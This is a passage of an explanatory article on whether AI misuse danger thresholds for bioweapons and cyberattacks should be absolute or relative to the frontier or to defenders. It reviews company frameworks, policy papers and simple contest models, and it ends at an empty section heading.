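# Absolute and relative capability thresholds for catastrophic AI misuse

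## What it means for a danger threshold to be absolute or relative

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could contribute to severe harm, and at which its developer or a government therefore asks for special safeguards. Many of these thresholds concern misuse, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines as cases in which an AI system helps a person cause harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, limits the term to deliberate harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Researchers and officials disagree about whether such a threshold stays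 fixed as AI improves or moves with it.

A model that could help a novice make a known pathogen might, when it first appears, be among the most capable in the world and run in its developer's data centre. Three years later, a model of the same ability might run on a home computer, and far stronger models might exist. Is the later model less dangerous than the first was when it appeared?

The example is similar to a rule OpenAI already has in force. Its "High" threshold for biology covers a model that gives anyone with a basic technical background in the field meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

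The novice can learn the same things from the model in the fourth year as in the first, but the circumstances have changed. People who could never have used the model in the data centre now own a copy, and no company can refuse their requests or close their accounts. Vaccine makers and health agencies have had three years to prepare and now have better models to help them. A novice who lacks this particular model may also find several others just as good. Some of these changes make the second situation worse than the first and some make it better, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the answer.

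Three terms recur in the dispute. The frontier is the set of most capable AI models in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability rather than by a fixed number of parameters or amount of training compute, and the boundary shifts as the technology advances. The capability level at which a rule for "frontier models" applies therefore shifts too. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a task from using an AI model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The model on the home computer is most likely open-weight, since developers who sell access to a model usually keep it on machines they control.

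### The rival tests

Let c be a model's capability at the dangerous task, F(t) the capability of the best model at time t, and d(t) the capability of the people and tools that defend against the attack. The competing answers can then be written as a few inequalities.

| Test | The model is dangerous if | What can change the verdict on an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | c ≥ T | Nothing, once T is set |
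| Relative to the frontier | c ≥ F(t) − k | Progress at the frontier |
| Relative to defenders | c ≥ d(t) + m | Progress in defence |
| Marginal | chance of harm with the model exceeds chance of harm at the baseline | A new choice of baseline, or new tools within it |

Here k is how far a model can trail the best one and still count as dangerous, and m is the lead an attacker needs over defenders. The baseline is the set of tools a would-be attacker is assumed to have without the model.

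A hypothetical example shows how much the tests can disagree. Suppose the pathogen becomes makeable at a score of 60, the best model reaches 60 today, the frontier gains 20 points a year, and k is 10. On the absolute test, today's model is dangerous now and will still be dangerous in three years. On the frontier test, it stops being dangerous after six months, when the frontier passes 70, and after three years it trails by 60 points. The defenders' test can't be applied until someone measures the defences. If they start at 50 and m is 10, a modest improvement is enough for the model to stop counting as dangerous, but if they don't improve, it remains dangerous however far the frontier advances. The frontier test can therefore stand in for the defenders' test only where defences keep pace with the best models, which depends on hospitals and network administrators as much as on AI.

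The result of a marginal test depends on the baseline. The model on the home computer may add almost nothing to what a person could otherwise download that year, but measured against the tools of a fixed earlier date, it adds as much as it ever did. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its biological threshold, measuring help to novices against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold is worded as a marginal one but behaves like an absolute one, because a model that meets it in 2025 will meet it in any later year.

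Anterola and colleagues put the marginal idea into a formula. For each route to harm j, the expected harm in a year is

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

where N_j is the number of attempts, P_j the chance that an attempt succeeds and h_j the harm done by a success. The model's contribution is this product with AI minus the same product without it, added up over all the routes. A model can therefore add harm by drawing in more attackers, by making each likelier to succeed or by making each success worse. Suppose ten people a year attempt something with a 1% chance of success, which means one success a decade. A model that doubles the chance brings that to one every five years. If the same model then spreads until forty people try, the figure is eight successes a decade, with no change at all in what the model can do. The paper has a separate multiplier for this, which is 1 when the public reaches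 the model through its developer's servers and can be higher for open weights. How high it should be is guesswork so far. The values in the paper's worked example, on cyberattacks, are the researchers' own illustrative estimates, and for biology they judged the evidence too thin to support any number.

Companies apply different tests to the same danger. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

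Another position rejects every threshold that compares c alone with a limit. According to NIST, misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences, and an attack usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. If so, the same c could be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

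The choice of test matters for policy because the best model of the day costs more to train each year, while the cost of reproducing any particular level of performance drops steeply once someone has reached it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time, and a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing need only watch the few developers who can afford them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner places AI for bioweapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure in this second class.

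Toner compares AI to a hypothetical world in which the quantity and enrichment of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could at first monitor a handful of enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but Toner estimates that an AI task often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of processors, but they cannot stop someone from running eight in a basement.

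Toner concludes that governments should use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for it, and not count on stopping the spread for good. The argument depends on bioweapons belonging in the fixed-capability class, which Toner mostly takes as given. In a footnote, Toner considers the opposing view, that the frontier is what counts because the newest models can defend against anything weaker, and replies that this may work to some extent in some cases.

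Absolute and relative thresholds also behave differently when regulators put numbers on them. Laws have so far tended to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would catch. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and they expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones rising each year. For a "frontier-connected" threshold, which catches only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 models a year. The database behind these forecasts lists only notable models, so the true counts are probably higher, particularly well below the frontier. A regulator with a fixed staff would find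 the frontier-connected threshold much easier to administer, but it might miss dangerous models.

### One gain in efficiency, two effects

Why should one technology produce both a rising frontier and a falling price for old capabilities? Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, answer with a short model. A developer invests i dollars in computing. The price performance of hardware, f_h, turns the money into a compute budget, a number of operations. The efficiency of algorithms, f_a, turns those operations into performance, p:

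p = f_a(f_h(i))

Each year, chips perform more operations per dollar and algorithms achieve more with each operation, so both functions rise and the same i yields a higher p.

On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve shifts up and to the left. The same investment buys better performance (the performance effect), and the same performance costs less (the access effect). If one dollar now buys what four did before, a model that cost $100 million costs $25 million, and a developer who still spends $100 million gets what $400 million would have bought.

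The pair of effects comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which treated an efficiency gain as equivalent to having more data, so that a developer with quantity d performs as if it had some larger quantity g(d). If more data always improves performance, every developer does better than before. If g is also continuous, some smaller quantity of data is now enough for the old result. Under these assumptions, neither effect can occur without the other, and the same logic applies if the input is money instead of data.

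Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. Any model above a certain level of performance has "Capability X". Nobody can reach it at the start, but the large investor does at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3. Their figure has no numbers, so the following are made up: the three budgets are 100, 10 and 1, efficiency improves tenfold at each step, and X would cost 1,000 at starting prices.

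| Time | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 (reaches X) | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 (reaches X) | 100 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 (reaches X) |

At time 3, the individual reaches the level the large investor had at time 1, but the large investor still has a hundred times as much as the individual, as at the start. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the same work, adds a second, more dangerous Capability Y, which the leader already has by the time the secondary actor reaches X. In the table, Y would be at 10,000.

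Under the absolute view, the danger depends on who can reach a fixed level of capability. In the table, the 1,000 that marks X appears first with one developer, then with a second tier of companies and finally with anybody. If X is enough to make a pathogen, the danger grows at every step. Under the frontier view, the danger depends on how the entries in each row compare. Whoever has just reached X faces someone with ten or a hundred times the resources, who reached X earlier and may have built defences against it. Each view rests on one of the two effects, and since the effects occur together, falling costs alone cannot show which view is right.

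Pilz and colleagues conclude both that dangerous capabilities will spread and that leaders may be able to use stronger models to protect against weaker ones. They doubt that this protection extends to every field, since even a very capable predictor of protein structures might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also observe that a small lead brings outsized rewards in contests such as trading or litigation, where only beating an opponent matters. Breaking into a defended network is somewhat like these contests, but growing a pathogen is not, because the biology gets no harder when a better model comes out. A relative threshold is therefore harder to justify for pathogens.

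The lead may not last, because some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. When the leaders reach a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and the others catch up. F(t) then stays at its maximum, so "within k of the frontier" is a fixed level and the relative threshold becomes an absolute one.

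The equation also shows a weakness in thresholds set in FLOP. A legal limit of 10^25 FLOP fixes the compute budget, but f_a keeps rising, so models trained just under the limit become more capable every year. The limit is therefore absolute only in compute, and a model with Capability X will eventually fall below it.

### What the model assumes

Pilz and colleagues' curves are illustrations, and they make no claim about the slopes. They treat compute as the main determinant of what a model can do and assume that everyone has enough data. Their p is a technical measure, such as a language model's error in predicting text, whereas a capability is something the model can accomplish in the world. A capability may appear abruptly even though p improves smoothly, so it can be hard to tell beforehand what level of p corresponds to T.

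The story of the three actors also rests on three assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, all benefit equally from efficiency gains, and each can use only the models it trains. The paper later relaxes all three. In practice, leading developers' spending has grown fast. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many of their algorithmic advances. Both trends widen the gap between the leader and everyone else, which supports the frontier view.

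Some dangerous tools take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could matter a great deal for bioweapons. How far such a model's training compute falls below that of the largest training run is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

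The assumption that people can use only what they train fits the opening example worst, because the novice with the home computer did not train anything. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, the individual in the table can have Capability X as soon as the large investor does, instead of at time 3, given a machine able to run it. The release cannot be undone. From then on, what matters is the cost of running the model, but the equation covers only the cost of training.

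## The view that danger begins at a fixed level of capability

Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so it matters whether the model's usefulness to an attacker wears off with age. Those who believe in an absolute threshold think that for some kinds of harm it does not. Their argument, put together from several writers, has five steps:

1. Some harmful tasks have a fixed difficulty. Growing a known virus takes the same steps whoever attempts it and whatever AI models exist elsewhere.
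2. A model that gives a person enough help to complete such a task this year will give enough help in any later year.
3. More people can get such a model each year, because the cost of reaching its level falls and released copies stay in circulation.
4. A few of those people want to kill on a large scale.
5. A single success could be a catastrophe, so stopping most attempts is not enough.

If all five hold, the danger begins when the first model reaches the necessary level of capability. It then grows as that level becomes easier to reach, regardless of how capable the best models become.

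The argument depends most on the claim that the difficulty of causing harm is fixed. A chess program from 2005 loses to today's best programs but can still beat its owner, because its owner has not improved. Likewise, on the absolute view, the human body does not become harder to infect when a company releases a better model.

Computer networks are a less clear case. Software makers repair flaws, so an attack that works this year may fail next year. Toner still puts attacks on critical infrastructure in the fixed class, and allows that operators might find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. If so, the attacks stay equally difficult only because operators haven't overhauled their security, which is a weaker reason to call the difficulty fixed than any in biology.

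In the earlier example, forty people a year each have a 2% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. A society can live with those odds while it works to improve them if a success means a dozen deaths, but if a success means a pandemic, it probably has only a year or two before one starts.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expressed a short version of the idea as a joke. Under his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", "the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by 1 point" every 18 months. The name plays on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Yudkowsky's version, the task gets no easier, but tools do more of the work, so the person needs less intelligence.

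Taken literally, the joke shows how a slow fall in the requirement can rapidly increase the number of people who meet it. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so in a world of eight billion people, about 250,000 would score at least 160, about 11 million at least 145 and about 180 million at least 130. A requirement that started at 160 would fall to 145 after 22.5 years and to 130 after 45. Suppose that one person in a million, at every level of intelligence, would like to destroy the world. The expected number of people with both the wish and the ability would rise from about 0.25 to 11, and then to about 180.

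Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue about forecasting, calls the law a "serious-joke" and argues that even if it were exactly true, nobody could use it to work out when the Earth would be destroyed, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today. People would know they had a serious problem, but they could not tell when it would become an emergency until the crisis began.

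Absolute thresholds for AI have the same gap. Researchers can chart how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheap, but these charts don't show T, the level at which the harm becomes possible. A company or government that wants to write T into a rule needs other evidence, such as trials of what novices can do with a model's help.

### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes this argument about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

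An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass, and considers how the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to contain the discovery. Few colleagues would agree to stop publishing without knowing why, and telling them would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, the expelled researchers would wonder what the danger was, and some would guess right. A ban on the ingredients would have to cover glass, metal and batteries. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are still destroyed, and the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity.

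Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Building a bomb requires a fixed level of capability, but reaching that level takes a scarce material that governments can guard. A fixed threshold is therefore dangerous only if the means of reaching it become common. AI models do become common, but a biological attack also needs laboratory supplies, which may remain scarce.

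Bostrom's other comparison explains why biology dominates this debate. It involves two equally hard tasks, each of which takes a team of five semi-skilled people a year. If such a team could build one small, bulky nuclear device, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If it could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after release at a single point, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, since one success would be enough.

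The more destructive a single success would be, the harder it can be to achieve and still endanger the world, so T depends on how much harm counts as catastrophic. Bostrom is concerned with events at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. OpenAI's framework counts thousands of deaths as severe harm. A model could cross a threshold set for the smaller harm while remaining far below one set for the larger.

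The argument also depends on some people being willing to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Two organisations are weak evidence for a rate per million, and Bostrom's figure is a guess.

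The conclusion is less sensitive to the guess than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from an easy means of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The answer might be one, if a single person could kill everybody, or it might be thousands. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If R people are both willing and able, the chance that R is enough is then proportional to log R, and halving R cuts that chance by the fraction

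log 2 / log R

which is 10% when R is a thousand and 5% when R is a million. By the same formula, doubling the number of people who can use a dangerous model adds only a little to the risk. Wider access matters because it can multiply that number by thousands.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world is safe. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

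This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's claim of a steady trend. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a threshold exists, because recorded deaths would stay flat until somebody crossed the threshold. But a flat record doesn't support that claim either. The well-documented fall in the cost of AI performance can't replace evidence from attacks, because it measures what computers can do rather than what attackers have done.

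### Policing, non-proliferation or preparation

People who accept this diagnosis disagree about what to do. Bostrom's general remedy is preventive policing, the capacity to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Secrecy would fail for the reasons Szilard found, and penalties don't deter people who don't mind dying. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he does not present the case as settled. The proposal is open to Hanson's further worry that policy made with very unlikely, extreme cases in mind may be bad policy for everything else.

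In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) prefer controlling the technology to watching everyone who might use it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and they judge that attackers have the advantage in biology. Under their non-proliferation programme, governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft, and technical safeguards would make models less likely or able to help with attacks.

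They also draw a red line at releasing the parameters of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. This threshold is purely absolute because it is based on what an expert can do, which doesn't change when a new model appears. A model that crosses the line this year will still be over it even when it is the weakest on the market.

Toner thinks the premises of the usual case for non-proliferation are basically right. As she summarizes them, AI is getting better at coding and science, which could make massively harmful attacks much easier. There are enough malicious people that some will try, society cannot reliably stop them at present, and one attack could kill millions. She rejects only the conclusion that managing the risk requires strict and lasting controls on access.

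Toner's objection rests on her story in which a bomb requires less and less uranium, so controls have to reach more and more people. The story resembles Bostrom's thought experiment, except that the bomb becomes easy to build in stages instead of being easy from the day of its discovery. This difference matters a great deal for policy because a government can see what is coming during the early stages.

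The disagreement is narrower than Toner makes it sound. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and present it as a way to buy time for society to become more resilient, whereas Toner reads them as wanting to keep misusable models out of people's hands indefinitely. Toner herself supports developers keeping the newest models private for months or years before comparable open ones appear. She also reports that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, turn out to want delays of a year or two. Both sides want some delay, but they differ over how long it can last and how much intrusion it would justify. Pilz and colleagues take a middle position. They advise governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, but to develop ways of restricting the few that heavily favour the attacker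 before those spread.

### How a fixed level can move

All these remedies are reasons to doubt the argument's weakest premise, that T stays fixed. The biology of a virus may not change, but the difficulty of causing a catastrophe with it depends on the defenses against it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse suspicious requests. An attacker with the same model then needs more skill to succeed, so T rises. Vaccines, antiviral drugs and stockpiled masks may not stop someone from making the virus, but they limit how many people it kills, so an attack that would once have been a catastrophe may become a contained outbreak.

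Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy means of destruction, and closing when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to contain the damage. Such protection may be impossible against some weapons, and Bostrom suspects nuclear weapons are an example. In that case, the world would stay vulnerable permanently.

T can also fall. Bostrom would prefer that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, because machines that anyone could buy would remove an obstacle. If such machines became common anyway, less help from an AI model would be enough, and a threshold that a regulator set correctly in 2025 would be too lax a few years later. A released model's own capability is not entirely fixed either. Toner mentions that someone might find techniques that suddenly make models already in wide circulation much better at hacking.

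The threshold is still absolute in the sense that it does not depend on the frontier of AI capability, although it does change with protections against misuse. In the earlier example, T is 60. If governments required DNA screening and filled their vaccine stores, and this raised T to 75, a model that scores 60 would no longer be sufficient, even if AI research had stopped in the meantime.

This makes the absolute test similar to the one that compares attackers with defenders, and in practice the two may often give the same result. They differ when defenders have better tools that they haven't yet used. An AI model that can design a vaccine in an afternoon improves the defenders' capability immediately, but it doesn't raise T until a factory has made the vaccine and people have received it.

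Toner calls the time available to prepare the "adaptation buffer". It runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until it is widely available. If the necessary protections take four years and the buffer lasts two, society is exposed for two years. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by temporarily delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that work on defences can start sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was on the cusp of giving such help.

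Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances quickly and several threats arrive together. If no protection against a capability is possible, even a long buffer only postpones the danger. The case for Bostrom's policing or for lasting controls is strongest for such capabilities.

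## The view that only models near the frontier are dangerous

Many proposals for regulating AI focus on the newest models and barely address older ones. People who defend this focus often conflate three claims. The first is that new dangers appear first in the most capable models. The second is that governments can still supervise the frontier long after too many people can reach a fixed level of capability to supervise them all. The third and strongest is that defenders with newer models can defeat attackers with older ones.

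The old model on the novice's home computer can still explain how to make a pathogen. The claim about where dangers first appear concerns when somebody finds them, and the claim about supervision concerns what a government can manage, so both could be true while the old model remains dangerous. Only the claim about defenders implies that it has become safe. A relative threshold for danger therefore depends on that claim, though the other two may be good reasons to watch the frontier.

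### Where new dangers appear

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) says that in the near term, extreme risks will be "especially concentrated on the frontier". It defines frontier models as those that are close to, or exceed, the average capability of the best existing models and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. More capable models are concerning because they do well at more tasks, and killing on a large scale is so difficult that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they attempt it. Novel models are also concerning because researchers don't yet understand them well.

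*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can test for everything a broad model might do, so abilities that appear abruptly may go unnoticed. Because a regulator who waited for proof of danger would act too late, the paper advises regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art model could be dangerous. It did not consider any model in use in 2023 dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety.

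This is a strong case for testing new models first, but not for ceasing to worry about them later. A model can still do all the same tasks after researchers have studied it and it is no longer novel. Shevlane and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if misused. This is an absolute test because it doesn't compare the model with others, so a model that counts as highly dangerous at the frontier will still count as highly dangerous years later.

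Anderljung and colleagues likewise define "frontier AI" by how dangerous a model is rather than how it compares with other models. They suggest looking at the state of the art while nobody knows which capabilities are dangerous. Once regulators have identified some dangerous systems, they should be able to recognise other training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even if those runs don't advance the state of the art. Some of the group would prefer to define the frontier by novelty, for example as models trained with more compute than any system already in use. A regulator could then apply the rule without first judging how dangerous a model is, but the rule would not cover a company that reproduced a dangerous model three years later.

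The paper also considers exempting any model expected to perform worse than the best one already shown to be safe. Like a relative threshold, this cutoff would rise each time a stronger model passed its tests. But it would stop rising once a model failed, even if the frontier kept advancing, so it would approach the absolute threshold T from below. The exemption would be hard to apply in practice, because a developer with a better algorithm or better data might build a more dangerous model with less compute, and a regulator would struggle to predict which of two models will perform better.

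People may also discover a dangerous capability long after the first model to have it has left the frontier. Users found that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered a string of characters that made it malfunction. Pilz and colleagues expect that, without rigorous testing, people will discover some dangerous capabilities only once a model is widely available. So even if a large developer is the first to build a dangerous model, others may discover the danger before it does.

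### What governments can supervise

One argument for frontier rules is that they are more feasible, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule fixed at GPT-3's level would have covered very few developers in 2020 and dozens four years later. Bernardi and colleagues expect that rules tied to absolute capability might someday apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules based on relative performance, they write, "may remain more feasible". Kumar and Manning's forecast supports this argument, since only the fixed threshold covers a growing number of models each year.

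Helen Toner and Timothy Fist reached a similar judgement after a series of workshops in 2023. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, they distinguish models at or near the cutting edge from models above some level of risk, and point out that the second group will come to include many that are far behind the state of the art. They think the first group is more feasible to regulate, and would begin with a register in which developers report the compute, test results and safety practices behind new models. Toner's later argument that bioweapons are a fixed-capability problem is consistent with this. A government could use such a register to see what is coming, but it would give no protection against models that people have already downloaded.

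A regulator with few staff might sensibly apply its rules only to models near the frontier, but this would not show that other models are harmless. Bernardi and colleagues do not assume that they are. They write that relative rules would still need to go with adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from a capability after it has spread. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to get into an organisation's network. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails and plant false documents among its files so that stolen ones are worth less. Relative rules would need much less adaptation if models became harmless as they fell behind the frontier.

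The feasibility argument is also limited because Anderljung and colleagues' proposals partly rely on the most capable models remaining expensive. They suggest that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to protect society against dangerous uses. If performance reached a ceiling, the number of models close to the frontier would keep growing, which would cause a similar problem.

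### Newer defenders against older attackers

Two examples that Toner reports illustrate the claim about defenders. In one, a defender uses a GPT-6-level model to stop hacking by a GPT-5-level one. In the other, a defender uses Claude 5's knowledge of medicine to develop vaccines against viruses that someone engineered with Claude 4. The AI company Anthropic has acted on the same idea through *Project Glasswing*, which gives organisations responsible for critical software early access to a new model so that their defenders have a head start.

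Defenders may also have more computing power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, predicts that defenders will get much more intelligence out of the same models because they have more compute, and will sometimes have more advanced models too. In 2024 he had relied on compute alone, arguing in remarks that TIME reported that institutions with more of it could keep bad actors in check as long as everyone had similar generations of models. The argument from compute could hold even if model performance reached a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that even when the leaders' models are hardly better than anyone else's, the leaders can run more copies of them, or run them faster.

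Both versions assume that defenders are better equipped than attackers. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected in the same TIME article that not all large actors are benevolent. A hostile government may have a lot of compute. The assumption is more plausible when the attackers are terrorists or lone criminals, who rarely have much compute.

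*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a simple model of phishing to show how better defence could cancel out better attack. The attacker wants at least one employee to click on a link before any person or machine raises the alarm. Each extra email makes both a click and an alarm more likely, so the attacker chooses the number of emails that gives the best chance of getting in unnoticed.

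With ordinary emails, which 3% of recipients click on, the attacker's chance of success is 28%. If AI writes emails as persuasive as those that skilled humans tailor to one person, the click rate rises to 30% and the chance of success to 84%. If automatic detectors then improve from catching 1% of the emails to catching 25%, the chance falls back to 28%, even though the attacker's AI is as good as before. By the same formula, it would be 15% if detectors caught half the emails and 3% if they caught nine in ten.

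Lohn and Jackson's calculation shows that a fixed ability to attack can lose most of its value if defenders can keep improving at the specific thing that stops it. But they chose these improvements to see what would follow from them, and they warn that their models are highly uncertain. They also do not compare older AI with newer AI.

### A contest in which only the ratio matters

Economists have a standard way to describe such struggles, the contest function, which turns two sides' efforts into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses a common form based on the ratio of the efforts. With the attacker's capability a and the defender's capability d in place of efforts, the chance p that an attack succeeds is

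p = a^m / (a^m + d^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. (In the earlier table of tests, m stood for the lead an attacker needs.) If the two sides are equal, p is one half whatever m is. When m is close to zero, the contest is almost a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, and the function becomes the test relative to defenders, with a required lead of zero. Hirshleifer had battles, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns in mind, so applying the function to AI models is an extrapolation.

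Suppose an attacker's capability is 30, the defender's is 60 and m is 2. Then

p = 30² / (30² + 60²) = 900 / 4,500 = 20%

If both capabilities double, to 60 and 120, the chance of success p is 3,600 / 18,000, which is still 20%, even though both the attacker and the defender can now do things that were impossible before.

Suppose the attacker keeps the model that scores 60 while the defender's capability doubles twice more. The last row of the table shows a different kind of task, in which an attack succeeds whenever the attacker's capability, a, reaches a fixed level, T = 60.

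| Chance of success for an attacker at 60 | Defender at 120 | Defender at 240 | Defender at 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio contest, m = 1 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Ratio contest, m = 2 | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Ratio contest, m = 4 | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Fixed level, T = 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the ratio contests, the old model becomes less useful to the attacker as the defender improves, and its usefulness falls faster when an advantage is more decisive. In the fixed-level task, the defender's gains have no effect, because d does not appear in the condition for success. The doubling from 30 to 60, which left the ratio contest unchanged, takes the attacker from certain failure to certain success in this task.

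The mathematics cannot show which row describes a real attack. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya observe in *Contest Functions* that the ratio form gives the same result when all efforts grow in proportion, and suggest that this convenience probably explains its popularity. The frontier view is correct under the ratio form because of this property, which the formula assumes.

Hirshleifer himself preferred a function that depends on the difference between the two sides' capabilities. With this function, p stays the same when both sides gain the same number of points, and a defender who keeps twice the attacker's capability does increasingly well as both grow. The two forms are identical if the difference function uses the logarithm of capability. AI capability has no natural unit, so it is hard to say even in principle whether a defender needs to stay ahead by a fixed number of points or by a fixed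 multiple.

Real attacks may also combine a contest with a fixed obstacle. Jia and colleagues describe a version for contests that can end in a draw, which adds a constant b to the bottom of the fraction:

p = a^m / (b + a^m + d^m)

For an attack, b could stand for the difficulty of the task itself, which defeats many attempts before any defender has to act. With the same starting values of 30 and 60, m at 2 and b at 85,500, the attack has a 1% chance of success. If both sides double their capability, the chance rises to 3.5%, and if both reach ten times their starting level, it rises to about 17%. New models therefore become more dangerous even when the defender keeps the same proportional lead, because the difficulty of the task matters less as attackers become more capable. An attacker who stays at 60 while the defender improves still loses ground, so old models do become less dangerous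 in this version.

### What the claim about defenders needs

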